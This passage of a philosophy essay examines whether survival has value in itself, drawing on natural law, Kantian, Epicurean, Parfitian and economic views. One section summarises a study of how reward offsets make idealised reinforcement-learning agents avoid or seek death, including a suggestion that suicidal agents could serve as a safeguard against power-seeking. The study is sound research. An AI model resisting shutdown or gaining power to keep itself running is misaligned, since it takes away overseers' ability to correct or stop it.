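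How much self-preservation demands depends on what the agent is preserving. If every choice must preserve her bodily life, then nobody could choose to die, but the mother plainly does. She has to exist while she makes the choice, but not afterwards. Piper, however, ties self-preservation to the consistency of an agent's preferences, and so to personal continuity. On that reading, an agent preserves herself by remaining one coherent chooser. A woman who dies for the child she has loved for ten years may preserve herself in this sense until she dies, while a person who lives for decades with no stable preferences might not.

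Piper's idea fits the way healthy people deliberate. They weigh jobs and holidays against each other but hardly ever weigh their own survival, though every option assumes it. However, the idea doesn't help someone decide how much risk to run for a better job. She would need to compare her survival with other things, which she can't do if survival is a presupposition and so has no utility.

### Life among the basic goods

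The natural law tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, counts life among the things worth pursuing for their own sake. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis names seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Each is a reason for acting that needs no further reason. Finnis thinks that practical reasoning has to start somewhere and that these goods are self-evidently worth pursuing, so he doesn't try to prove that they are. For instance, someone who pulls a stranger out of a river seldom has to explain what further purpose the stranger's life serves.

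Unlike Rand, Finnis does not put life above everything else. None of the seven goods is a mere means to another, and none is objectively the most important. A scholar can organise her life around knowledge, although if she were drowning she would no doubt think about life first. Finnis also denies that the goods can be measured against each other on a common scale. He adds that one must never choose to destroy or damage a basic good directly, even for the sake of another. This rule does not forbid accepting one's own death as a side effect, so it does not condemn the mother, who aims to get her son off the road and whose plan does not depend on her being hit.

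Appeals to self-evidence have little force against people who don't find the claim evident, and many see nothing good in the empty life that Lee describes. Finnis's category of life also includes health and freedom from pain as well as survival, and including those two may be what makes life look so obviously good. Someone could agree that health is worth having for its own sake but see no value in spending thirty years in a dreamless coma.

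Lee's argument against a bonus for life itself doesn't directly apply to Finnis's view, since it adds up goods and bads on a single scale, which Finnis rejects. But rejecting the scale also means giving up the single ranking of all outcomes that an expected utility calculation needs. If no fact settles whether ten more years of life are better than, worse than or exactly as good as finishing a great work of scholarship, the agent has no single utility function and can't use the theory to decide what to do. Finnis would accept that and say that she must commit herself to a plan of life.

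### A worth that is not a benefit

In *Beyond Price*, a collection of essays on birth and death, Velleman (2015) argues against deciding whether to go on living by weighing the benefits of one's future against its burdens. He objects that this common approach leaves out the value of the person who would die. Following Kant, he holds that rational nature is "beyond price", meaning that one must not weigh it against self-interest.

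He argues, in part, that what is good for a person matters only because the person matters. If the person didn't matter, there would be no point in caring whether things went well for him. Ending a person's life for his own good is therefore a little like selling a painting to pay for its frame. A person's worth in this sense doesn't make his life go better for him, as a pleasant afternoon does, and no amount of misery cancels it.

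Velleman distinguishes respecting something from pursuing it, using a patient's autonomy as his example. A doctor can pursue autonomy by giving the patient as many options as possible. Or she can respect it by refusing to act on reasons she could not share with him, which may not add to his options. Likewise, respecting a person need not mean making his life as long as possible. Velleman even thinks that respect can require helping someone to die, when illness is irremediably compromising his dignity as a rational being (not the dignity of walking unaided or controlling one's bowels). But illness that does this will probably also impair the patient's ability to decide. Velleman concludes, knowing that many people will dislike it, that someone who can still choose death with a clear mind has, in that very ability, a reason not to choose it yet.

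The hard case for Velleman is a patient who is fully lucid, in great pain and sure to get worse. On the deprivation account, an early death may take nothing good from her, and many people would think it cruel to tell her that her lucidity counts against her. Velleman says only that choosing an early death would be wrong in the majority of cases, which leaves room for exceptions. It is also unclear who gets to say what respect for her requires, since she might think that she respects her own reason by acting on it.

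Even if Velleman is right, he has not shown that people should rank their own survival above other people's. The mother and her son both have this kind of worth. Since she gives up her life for him and not for any benefit to herself, a ban on weighing persons against self-interest doesn't apply to her.

### Bonus, priority or constraint

The claim that life is an end in itself can mean at least three things in a theory of choice. Let V(o) be the utility of everything an agent cares about in an outcome o except survival itself. V(o) includes the utility of what she expects to enjoy and achieve if she lives.

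- **Fixed bonus.** Being alive adds a set amount b, so that U(o) = V(o) + b if she is alive in o, and U(o) = V(o) if she is not. She then maximises expected utility as usual.
- **Absolute priority.** She picks the act that gives her the best chance of survival, and looks at V only to break ties.
- **Constraint.** She strikes out certain acts as forbidden, and picks whichever of the rest has the highest expected V.

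These can lead to three different choices in the same situation. A woman's daughter has liver failure. The woman can wait for another donor, give part of her own liver, or give all of it and die. Her daughter's survival has utility 10 for her, and the contents of her own future have utility 3. The probabilities are invented, and the example greatly exaggerates the danger of the partial operation to make the differences easy to see.

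| Option | She survives | Her daughter survives | Expected V | Expected utility with a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a donor | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 7 |
| Give part of her liver | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| Give her whole liver | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With a bonus of 2, she gives her whole liver. If survival has absolute priority, she waits, because that is the only option with no risk to her. If she may risk her life but may not have herself killed, she gives part of her liver.

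If her bonus were above about 2.6, giving part of her liver would be better than giving all of it, and above 27, waiting would be best. So a woman with a bonus of 30 and a woman who gives her survival absolute priority would both wait. If surgeons reduced the partial operation's risk to the mother to one in ten thousand, the woman with the bonus of 30 would agree to it, because it would be worth about 38 to her and waiting would be worth 35. The other woman would still refuse, even if the risk were one in a billion. Absolute priority therefore means that no gain in anything else can make up for any loss in the chance of survival, which even a very strong wish to live does not imply.

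Rand's doctrine, taken literally, is close to absolute priority without the tie-break. Adding the tie-break solves the anaesthetic case, because a person who is equally likely to survive either way can now spend $5 to avoid pain. It doesn't solve the execution case, because she still chooses crucifixion if priority goes to the longer survival.

Constraints differ in which acts they forbid. A natural law view forbids the woman to give her whole liver if she counts as intending her own death, though a defender might say that she intends only to donate the organ and foresees that she will die. Velleman's constraint would probably permit the donation, because she isn't trading herself for her own benefit. Constraints also differ from the other two readings in how they treat ordinary risks. A woman who would never have herself killed might still climb mountains or turn down a life-extending drug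 with unpleasant side effects. Her b could be 0, because she can believe she must not destroy her life without giving its continuation any terminal value in a utility function over outcomes.

Of the three readings, only the fixed bonus simply adds a terminal value of survival to the agent's other ends, as when the novelist assigned a utility of 2 to being alive in itself. It is also the most modest reading, because it lets other things outweigh survival, and a small bonus largely avoids Lee's objections. But none of the four arguments gives this reading much support. Rand's would establish far more if it worked, Piper's assigns survival no utility, and Finnis and Velleman reject the kind of weighing a bonus is meant for.

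### How a means can become an end

A person may want to live for its own sake without any argument for it. She may have first wanted to live for the sake of other things and then grown attached to living. John Stuart Mill described this process in *Utilitarianism* (1861), using money as his example. People at first want money only for what it will buy. Because they constantly associate it with getting what they want, many come to desire it for itself, and the desire to have it is often stronger than the desire to use it. Mill thought that money then becomes part of their idea of happiness. He said the same of power, fame and virtue.

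Staying alive is associated with satisfaction even more regularly than money is, so it is a good candidate for the same change. Suppose the novelist works out that her life is worth 5 to her, 3 from her book and 2 from her child, and from then on treats staying alive as worth 5 without recalculating. Twenty years later the book is in print, the child has grown up, and nothing has taken their place. If she stops caring whether she lives once she notices that her reasons have gone, the 5 was only an out-of-date estimate. If she notices and still wants to live, survival has become one of her ends. Until she notices, she might behave the same way in either case, so it is difficult to tell the two apart by watching her.

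Natural selection can produce a similar result without anyone having to learn it. Animals that eat and avoid predators leave more descendants, who inherit their hunger and fear. Eating helps spread an animal's genes, but the animal eats because it is hungry. Moen makes the same point about pleasure and pain in general. Their biological function is to prompt actions that promote life and reproduction, and if everyone suddenly became indestructible, the capacity for them would gradually disappear, assuming that maintaining it uses resources. Until then, an indestructible person would still mind being in pain.

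Natural selection explains why people have ends that they never chose and that usually keep them alive. It's less clear that survival is one of those ends. Hunger, fear of heights and the panic of suffocation each concern something narrower than survival, and someone could have all of them without wanting to be alive. Similarly, a wish to be free of pain gives nobody a reason to go on living. Humans, who know that they will die, may also have a general dread of death, but selection could have produced most of our self-protective behaviour without it.

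Nor does selection favour survival in all circumstances. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives at a cost to oneself can spread when

r × B > C

where r is how closely related the two are, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and C is the number the helper loses. Between parent and child, r is 1/2. If a parent who could expect one more child dies to save a daughter who will go on to have three, then r × B is 1.5 and C is 1, so the gene tends to spread. Inherited drives could therefore lead a parent to die for a child, as well as to cling to life when no child is in danger.

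## The Epicurean view that reflection removes the loss in death

Philosophers can agree that dying is usually a loss to the person who dies, whether they treat life as a means or as an end. Epicurus denied this. He thought life could be very good, but that anyone who reasons carefully will see that death takes nothing from the person who dies.

### Two arguments in one letter

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, starts from his hedonism:

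1. All good and evil lie in sensation.
2. Death ends all sensation.
3. So being dead is neither good nor evil for the person who has died.

A second argument, in the text of the letter that Diogenes Laertius preserved in his *Vitae philosophorum* (lives of the philosophers), doesn't depend on hedonism. Its first premise is unstated:

1. Something can be bad for a person only at a time when she exists.
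2. While she exists she is not dead, and once she is dead she no longer exists.
3. So there is no time at which being dead is bad for her.

Epicurus adds that if something causes no distress when it is present, any distress at the thought of it is groundless. Assuming there is no afterlife, he concludes that fear of death is a mistake. His conclusion is about being dead, so dying may still hurt and a parent's death may still be terrible for her child.

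The deprivation account holds that death is bad because of what it takes away, so its defenders can accept that being dead is not a bad condition to be in. Nagel (1970) makes this point in *Death* by comparing artists. Bach had more of the good of being alive than Schubert because he lived longer, but Shakespeare has not suffered more of the evil of death than Proust by being dead for longer. Most people also wouldn't mind spending three hundred years in suspended animation if they then resumed their lives, apart from losing their friends and surroundings. They mind the loss of conscious life. This leaves the question of whether a loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it.

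### The time before birth

Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC who followed Epicurus, compared the time after death with the time before birth. We can set out his argument like this:

1. The ages before a person was born were not bad for her, and she doesn't find them disturbing.
2. The time after her death will be just like them, since she won't exist then either.
3. So that time won't be bad for her, and she has no reason to find it disturbing.

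Nagel rejects the second premise. A woman who dies at 30 could have lived longer, so death deprives her of time she would otherwise have had. But she didn't lose the time before her birth, because anyone born much earlier would have been a different person.

Nagel doubted this reply, and in a footnote he credits Robert Nozick with a counterexample. Suppose that people grew from spores that had existed for ages, and that someone found a way to hatch them thousands of years early. People could then have been born much earlier and might regret having missed those years, but Nagel thinks this regret would differ from how many people feel about death. He concludes that Lucretius's argument still needs an answer.

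Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, also thinks the impossibility of an earlier birth is irrelevant, since people can regret things that could not have been otherwise. The Pythagoreans, for example, regretted that the square root of two is not a rational number. He thinks people are calm about the time before their birth because they are biased towards the future. He would rather have suffered for several hours yesterday than face one hour of pain later today. When he learns of a past ordeal that he has forgotten, he is indifferent to it, though it was certainly bad. So people's calm doesn't show that there was nothing bad about the time before their birth. Parfit says that if he could have been born around 1700 and still be much as he was, he would greatly regret having missed two and a half centuries and the company of Hume and Byron.

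This seems to me the better answer to Lucretius, although it explains the difference in people's attitudes without showing that the difference is rational. Parfit thinks the bias is bad for us. He imagines a man called Timeless, who looks back on past pleasures as happily as he looks forward to future ones. On his last day, Timeless has nothing to look forward to but has his whole life to look back on, so his position mirrors that of someone who has just begun to exist. He would dread death much less than most people do, but he could still wish that his life had been longer, so death would still be a loss to him.

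### Why a hedonist might regret death

Epicurus's hedonism also counts against his conclusion. If pleasure is good, fifty more pleasant years would seem to make a life better, and death at 30 would take them away. Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, says that Epicurus's hedonism implies that death normally harms people. Epicurus was right that death harms them at no particular time, but it can still harm them.

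The value of pleasure makes death harmful only if more pleasant years make a better life. Epicurus might have denied this, since he held that a happy life is better than a merely long one. In *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, Voorhoeve (2018) tries to resolve the tension with an Epicurean account of pleasure and a complete life. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore uses utility theory instead.

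### Judging a life by its best and worst periods

In *Life and Death* (2015), Binmore defends some of Epicurus's views against the utilitarian approach that welfare economists take for granted. He attaches utilities to states of mind and represents a life as a sequence of them, one for each period. The sequence has no entry for being dead, because the dead have no states of mind. The problem is then how to derive the value of the whole life from the utilities of its periods.

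For this he borrows from the theory of choice under uncertainty. The mathematician John Milnor, in *Games Against Nature* (1951), studied rules for choosing when one doesn't know which state of the world will turn out to be the actual one. One can picture a table with a row for each act, a column for each possible state, and a utility in each cell. Binmore lets the rows be lives and the columns be periods. Three of Milnor's axioms then become:

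- **Symmetry.** The order of the periods makes no difference.
- **Domination.** A life that is at least as good as another in every period is at least as good overall.
- **Duplication.** Repeating a period makes no difference.

These are enough to make everything between the best and the worst period irrelevant. By duplication, a life of two periods with utilities (0.2, 0.9) is exactly as good as both (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9). The life (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is at least as good as the first of these longer lives in every period, and no better than the second in any period. Since those two are equally good, it must be equally good too, so adding the middle period does not change the life's value.

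Milnor's other axioms settle how the best and worst periods combine. One of them requires that the ranking not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. The result is

value of a life = h × (best period) + (1 − h) × (worst period)

where h is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts, the rule goes back to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. In its original setting, h measures how optimistic the chooser is.

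Here are four lives, with h set at 0.5:

| Life | Best and worst only | Sum of all periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| The same, then ten more periods at 0.5 | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| The same three, then ten more at 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| A single period at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Under Binmore's rule, the first two lives are equally good, so someone who dies after three periods has lost nothing by missing the next ten. The longer life is much better if we use the sum instead.

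Binmore's rule has one clear advantage over the sum, which is that it gives the same ranking wherever the zero of the utility scale is. Subtracting 0.6 from every utility changes the sum to −0.2 for the first life and −1.2 for the second, so the longer life becomes worse. Anyone who adds up periods therefore needs a meaningful zero, a level at which a period is neither worth having nor worth avoiding, and a utility scale doesn't provide one.

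However, the rule doesn't quite support Epicurus's conclusion. If a woman dies after two periods at 0.2 and 0.5 but would have had a third at 0.9, her life is worth 0.35 instead of 0.55. Death is a loss for her because her best period was still to come. Under this rule, death makes no difference only to people who would have reached neither a new best nor a new worst.

### Does a repeated period add anything?

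Someone who adds up the utilities of the periods can accept symmetry and domination but has to reject duplication, so the disagreement between Binmore and Broome is about that axiom.

The axiom is very plausible in Milnor's setting. Suppose someone has no idea how likely rain is. She could split the state "it rains" into "it rains and a coin lands heads" and "it rains and a coin lands tails", which would give two columns with the same utilities. The split gives her no new reason to take an umbrella. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis take the idea further by assuming that the chooser knows only which consequences each act could have. They show that rules meeting two natural axioms depend only on the extreme consequences.

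But only one state of the world turns out to be actual, whereas a person lives through every period of her life, so a second good year isn't just another way of describing the first. Periods are arbitrary too, since we could divide a year into two halves without making anyone's life better, but that's no reason to ignore length. If we multiply the utility of each period by its duration before adding, dividing a year in two doesn't change the total either.

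Binmore's premise that utilities attach to states of mind offers a better defence. If a person is in the same state of mind again, it feels no different to her from the first time. If she notices that time has passed, or is glad that the pleasure has lasted, her state of mind has changed and the second period does not duplicate the first. Binmore cites a review by the neuroscientist David Eagleman of illusions in how people perceive time, which make it less obvious that clock time is the right measure of how much of a good experience someone has had.

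I don't think this defence is enough, because it covers only states of mind that are exactly alike, while the axiom applies to any periods with the same utilities. The ten extra periods at 0.5 could be a year in Rome, a year learning the cello and eight others quite unlike them, and under the rule they would still add no value. The rule also makes fifty years of toothache no worse than one, if every year is equally bad and nothing else in the life is worse. And it ranks the single period at 0.8 as the best life in the table. A child who dies after one happy year would then have done better than if she had lived to 80 with many years at 0.9 and one at 0.2. This is a much stronger claim than that death is nothing to her.

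The rule is also of little use for planning. Someone who has already had periods at 0.2 and 0.9 would have no reason to prefer ten years at 0.8 to ten years at 0.3. She could solve this by counting only the periods still to come, but one year at 0.8 would then be worth as much to her as ten. Binmore has shown that an agent can place no value on extra years of the same quality and still be consistent, but the examples suggest that few people would want to be such an agent.

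### Liberty, deception and making a will

People seem to want many things besides states of mind. They want to run their own lives even when somebody else might run them just as pleasantly. They don't want their friends to deceive them, even if they would never find out. They also make wills, although they won't be alive to see them carried out.

Binmore answers these objections by separating intrinsic from instrumental preferences, which correspond to terminal and instrumental values. On his view, a preference for liberty, honesty or making a will can be strong without being intrinsic. People who control their own lives can usually steer towards experiences they like. People with false beliefs make bad plans, and often discover the truth eventually. Someone who has made a will can stop worrying about her children.

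All this is true, but it may not be the whole explanation. Suppose the novelist can either pay a lawyer to draw up a will that protects her child, or take a free pill that makes her believe she has done so and gives her the same peace of mind. If peace of mind were all she wanted, she should take the pill and save the lawyer's fee, yet few parents would. An Epicurean could say that she has learned to care about wills because they usually bring peace of mind, as people come to care about money. But if she still wants the real will when she knows the pill would feel the same, she now wants it for more than the feeling. In the table of her values, her child's prospects added 2 to the value of her life, but Binmore could count only what she would experience of them.

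Nagel makes a similar point about betrayal. If unnoticed betrayals did no harm, it would be hard to explain why discovering one upsets people so much. The natural explanation is that the discovery makes them unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it makes people unhappy, they would have no good reason to be unhappy about it.

Nagel's most vivid case is an intelligent man whose brain injury reduces him to the condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs, and he doesn't mind his state. Most people would think something terrible has happened to him, though being a contented baby isn't terrible in itself. To see the misfortune, we have to compare him with the person he was and could still have been. Nagel thinks death is bad in the same way. The person who was alive suffers the loss, even if we can't say when they suffer it.

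Binmore could give the infant's state of mind a low utility because the man would have hated the prospect of it. That would make the injury bad for him even though he is content. It wouldn't explain why the undiscovered betrayal is bad, since the victim's states of mind are the same whether or not his friends are loyal.

Nagel holds that death is bad because of the life it takes away, but it is unclear which lost possibilities count. People usually regard Keats's early death as tragic but not Tolstoy's at 82, although Tolstoy also lost whatever life he would have had after that. Nagel suspects that losing life at 80 may be a misfortune even though it is normal. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, that would be no less awful for being normal. On the other hand, blindness is no misfortune for a mole, so perhaps missing a second century is no misfortune for a human being.

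### What if nobody later will be me?

Reflecting on Parfit's view that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival might also change how people see death. He holds that a person's continued existence involves no further fact, such as the survival of a soul, beyond physical and psychological continuity.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit supports his view of what matters with his Argument from Below. Its premise is that if one fact just consists in others, it can matter only if those others do. Suppose all his brain cells have a fatal defect and surgeons can replace them with healthy copies. They could replace a hundredth of his brain in each of a hundred operations, or remove the whole brain first and then put in all the copies. On one common account of identity, he survives the first procedure and dies in the second. Someone with his memories and character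 wakes up either way, and the only difference is the order in which the surgeons work. He thinks this order can't matter in itself, so it can't matter that he would "cease to exist" in the second.

The argument also bears on whether being alive has value in itself. If someone is irreversibly unconscious but her heart is beating, her being alive just consists in the working of her heart and other organs. Parfit asks whether the working of these organs would be good for her or anyone else. If it wouldn't, he concludes, it doesn't matter that she is still alive. Mark Johnston replies that her heartbeat could matter because it keeps her alive, even if it doesn't matter in itself. He adds that if all facts consisted in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves, Parfit's reasoning would make everything worthless. Parfit answers that his argument applies only where the connection is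 partly conceptual. Anyone who knows all about her heart and brain, and understands the word "alive", can work out whether she is alive, but nobody could work out the facts about a person just from physics and a knowledge of English.

Parfit found his conclusion consoling. In *Reasons and Persons*, he writes that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind. Instead of thinking "I shall be dead", he could think that no future experiences would be related in certain ways to his present ones. Some weaker links would remain, such as other people's memories of him and things they did on his advice. Described this way, his death seemed to him "less bad". He is reporting how the change affected him, and he allows that it may affect others differently.

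The argument could also make life seem worse. Parfit admits that, to someone who still believes in the further fact, ordinary survival will seem about as bad as being destroyed and replaced by a copy. People who accept his view might therefore care less about death because they care less about surviving, which is a different consolation from learning that death is harmless.

Anyone who accepts Parfit's account of what matters can still count an ordinary death as a loss if the years it prevented would have been good. Psychological continuity continues when surgeons copy a brain, but it ends when someone dies and leaves no copy. Parfit's redescription of death leaves out the word "I", but a woman who dies at 30 still misses fifty years of experiences that would have been continuous with hers.

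## Where being dead sits on an agent's utility scale

A utility scale has no natural zero, so being dead need not have a utility of 0, even if Epicurus was right that there is nothing good or bad in it. If we subtract 20 from the novelist's expected utilities of 14 for living and 7 for dying, living has a utility of −6 and dying −13. Her life is still worth 7 to her, and the −6 doesn't mean she would be better off dead.

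We can therefore tell whether a life is worth having only by comparing it with being dead on the same scale. We can easily forget this when we calculate a life's value from the value of its years, and the mistake can make an agent that should want to live choose to die.

### Better than what?

John Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that goodness in general is a matter of comparison and has no absolute zero. For example, "It's a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. Width, by contrast, does have an absolute zero, because saying that an electron has no width means more than that nothing is narrower. On Broome's view, someone who knew which of any two things was better would know everything about which things are good.

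Saying that a person's life is good can mean that going on living is better for her than dying now. Saying that her death would be bad makes the same comparison. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome measures both as the deprivation account does, by subtracting the value of her whole life if she dies now from the value of her whole life if she goes on living. Being dead needs no value of its own, since both options are lives and one is shorter.

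Broome thinks Epicurus and Nagel both went wrong by looking for something absolutely bad about death. A hedonist can deny that Nagel's examples, such as undiscovered betrayal, are harms. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, has an example that a hedonist can't easily dismiss, in which a thief steals someone's lottery prize before she learns that she has won. She feels nothing bad, but she misses the pleasures the money would have bought. A sensible hedonist would therefore say that one thing is better for a person than another if it gives her a greater balance of good sensations over bad ones. This is why Broome thinks Epicurus's own hedonism makes death a harm.

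Nagel asks whether it is a misfortune to die at 82. Broome replies that if more life is better, dying at 82 is worse than dying at 84 and better than dying at 81, and he thinks there is almost nothing to add. This seems right for decisions, because an 82-year-old considering an operation only has to compare the futures open to her. It is less satisfying as an account of grief, because how sad a death at 82 should make people may depend on which comparison is appropriate, and a ranking of possible deaths doesn't settle that.

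Adding up the years of a life still requires a zero for each year. Broome would say that an empty life, with nothing good or bad in it, has zero wellbeing, which leaves open whether it was good or bad that the person lived it. For example, if someone is unconscious from birth to death, we can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and knowing that her life was empty doesn't answer the question. Because pleasure and pain have natural zeros, an empty life might also seem to have zero goodness, and Broome suspects that Parfit had this in mind when he wrote of lives that are barely worth living.

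For someone deciding whether to go on living, it is more useful to assign 0 to a further year that would be exactly as good, by her own values, as dying just before it. An empty year is then above 0 if she values being alive as such, but may be below 0 if caring for her during it would exhaust her family.

### An agent that stops receiving percepts

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows what can happen when this zero's place on the scale is set by default. The paper uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a percept, which is an observation together with a numerical reward. The agent acts to maximise its expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. One of the paper's agents, AIμ, knows exactly how its environment works. Another, AIXI, has to learn this, and starts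 by giving some weight to every environment that a computer program could describe. Both are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run.

Martin and colleagues define death as the end of percepts. Each of the agent's actions is a response to what it has perceived so far, so if the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again. Normally the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to 1, but in these models they can add up to less, and the shortfall is the probability of death. Suppose the agent has a 0.7 chance of a percept with reward 1 and a 0.2 chance of a percept with reward 0.5. Its chance of dying is then 0.1, and its expected reward on the next step is

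0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8

This sum leaves out death, which has the same effect as including it with a reward of 0, even if nobody chose that value. Theorem 5 in the paper generalises this to any environment in which percepts may stop. Replacing the missing probability with a "death-state" that the agent can never leave, where it receives a reward of 0 at every step, doesn't change the value of any way of behaving, so the agent will act the same way with or without the replacement.

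According to Theorem 7, if no reward is negative, AIμ will never take an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, while at least one available action must have a positive value, because Martin and colleagues assume that not every available action is worth 0. According to Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative, AIμ will take an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever one is available, because every other action is worth less than 0.

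These two kinds of agent can differ by nothing more than a constant. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten steps with a reward of 0.6 at each. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the totals are:

| Rewards | Living for ten steps | Being dead for ten steps | What the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 per step alive, 0 per step dead | 6 | 0 | To live, by 6 |
| 1 less for each step alive | −4 | 0 | To die, by 4 |
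| 1 less for each step, alive or dead | −4 | −10 | To live, by 6 |

Adding the same constant to the utility of every complete outcome changes no decision. The first two rows differ because subtracting 1 from each reward takes 10 from the outcome in which the agent lives for ten steps and nothing from the one in which it dies at once, which changes the agent's preferences. In the third row, both outcomes lose 10, so the agent returns to its original choice. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number would also preserve that choice, since the utility of dying at once would stay at 0.

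Adding a constant of 1 to the reward for every step alive has the same effect as giving the agent a fixed bonus per year for life itself, the first version of the bonus that Lee criticised. A programmer who shifts the rewards from between −1 and 0 to between 0 and 1 has in effect added this bonus, perhaps without meaning to. We cannot tell from the total reward whether it includes such a bonus. A reward of 0.6 per step might come entirely from good things in the agent's life, or it might be a bonus of 1 for being alive minus 0.4 for an unpleasant existence, and the agent would behave the same way in either case.

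The utility of being dead can affect what an agent should choose even if it would clearly rather live. Suppose it can either take ten safe steps worth 0.6 each or accept a 0.3 chance of dying before the first step in exchange for steps worth 0.9 each. If being dead is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is more than the 6 from the safe steps. If being dead is worth −1 in total, the two options are equal, and if it is worth less, the agent should choose the safe steps.

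An agent that doesn't know its environment must also estimate how likely it is to die, and it can't learn from the best evidence of danger, its own death. Suppose it starts out giving equal odds to a safe environment and one where each step carries a 10% risk of death, and the two are otherwise alike. Every step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. The agent's probability that its environment is risky falls from 50% to about 26% after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows tends to 0 even if the risk is real. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it never jumps. Such an agent could rate being dead very low and still be reckless, because it underestimates the risk of what it is doing.

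The paper ends by tentatively suggesting that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of making itself more powerful. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### The missing constant in economics

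Economists met the same problem when they began to weigh longer lives against richer ones. A common formula for the utility of consuming an amount c in a year is

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Research on saving, asset prices and work suggests that γ is about 2, which makes u(c) equal to −1/c. Someone who consumes 2 units a year gets −0.5, and someone who consumes 10 gets −0.1. The negative signs don't matter when people are choosing how much to save, because −0.1 is still better than −0.5. But if we multiply by years of life and give being dead a utility of 0, forty years at 2 units come to −20. On these figures everybody would be better off dead, however rich they were, and each extra year would make things worse.

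Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), correct this by adding a constant b to the utility of each year:

u(c) = b + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

If b is 1, a year at 2 units is worth 0.5, and forty such years are worth 20. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with pointing out in 1988 that a constant like this changes how much people value longevity compared with goods, though it makes no difference in many other settings. Many earlier models left the constant out and kept γ between 0 and 1, where the original formula is positive. That avoids the absurd result about death but assumes that people tire of extra consumption more slowly than the evidence suggests.

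Consumption does not determine how large b should be, so Hall and Jones choose it to make the life of people in their late thirties in 2000 worth $3 million in the model. That is at the lower end of estimates of the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people give up for small reductions in their risk of death. It makes b equal to 26.00 in the units of the model, while a value of $5 million makes it 42.70. With the $5 million value, the best level of American health spending in 2000 would have been 28% of GDP, almost double the actual share.

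The constant also affects how the value of a year changes as people get richer. Measured in consumption, a year of life is worth

b × c^γ − c / (γ − 1)

With b at 1 and γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2 units of consumption to someone who consumes 2 and 12 units to someone who consumes 4, so doubling consumption makes the year six times as valuable. A rich person gains little utility from another television but a full year's worth from another year of life. Hall and Jones therefore expect the optimal share of American spending that goes to health to pass 30% by the middle of this century.

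Adding the constant doesn't make every life worth living. With b at 1, the utility of any year in which someone consumes less than 1 unit is still below 0, and however large b is, there is some level of poverty at which the formula makes death preferable. That is hard to believe of any particular person. The constant has to stand for everything people live for besides consumption, and it is the same for everyone. But a poor woman with a child she adores may have far more to live for than a rich man without friends.

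### Asking people where death belongs

Health economists have tried to find out where being dead belongs by asking people. In a time trade-off interview, the respondent imagines living for ten years in some state of ill health and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until the respondent can't choose between the two. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, which reports interviews from 2022, describes the calculation:

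value of the state = years in full health / 10

The scale defines full health as 1 and being dead as 0. If someone thinks ten years with severe arthritis would be as good as seven healthy ones, severe arthritis gets 0.7.

A respondent who would rather die at once than live in the state would give up all ten years, so the question can't measure how far below 0 she puts it. One solution is to add ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If she thinks all twenty years together are only as good as six healthy years, the ten bad years cancel out the value of four healthy ones, and the state gets −0.4.

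Researchers combine many such answers into a value set, a formula that gives a number to every state of health a questionnaire can describe. The most widely used questionnaires include the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, present the newest British set, which they based on interviews about 102 states. On 27 August 2026 it came into use at NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, compared it with its predecessors by scoring the answers of about 7,000 adults in each of two national health surveys:

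| Value set | Worst possible state | Adults in England below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Older UK set, 2014 survey | −0.594 | 1.5% |
| England set, 2017 survey | −0.285 | 0.7% |
| New UK set, 2017 survey | −0.567 | 1.2% |

Few people are in health states that the public rates as worse than being dead. Even adults who described their own health as very bad averaged 0.243 on the new scale. A score below 0 doesn't mean that the person would rather be dead, because it comes from other people's ratings of a short description of her health, which leaves out her children, her work and whatever else she has to live for.

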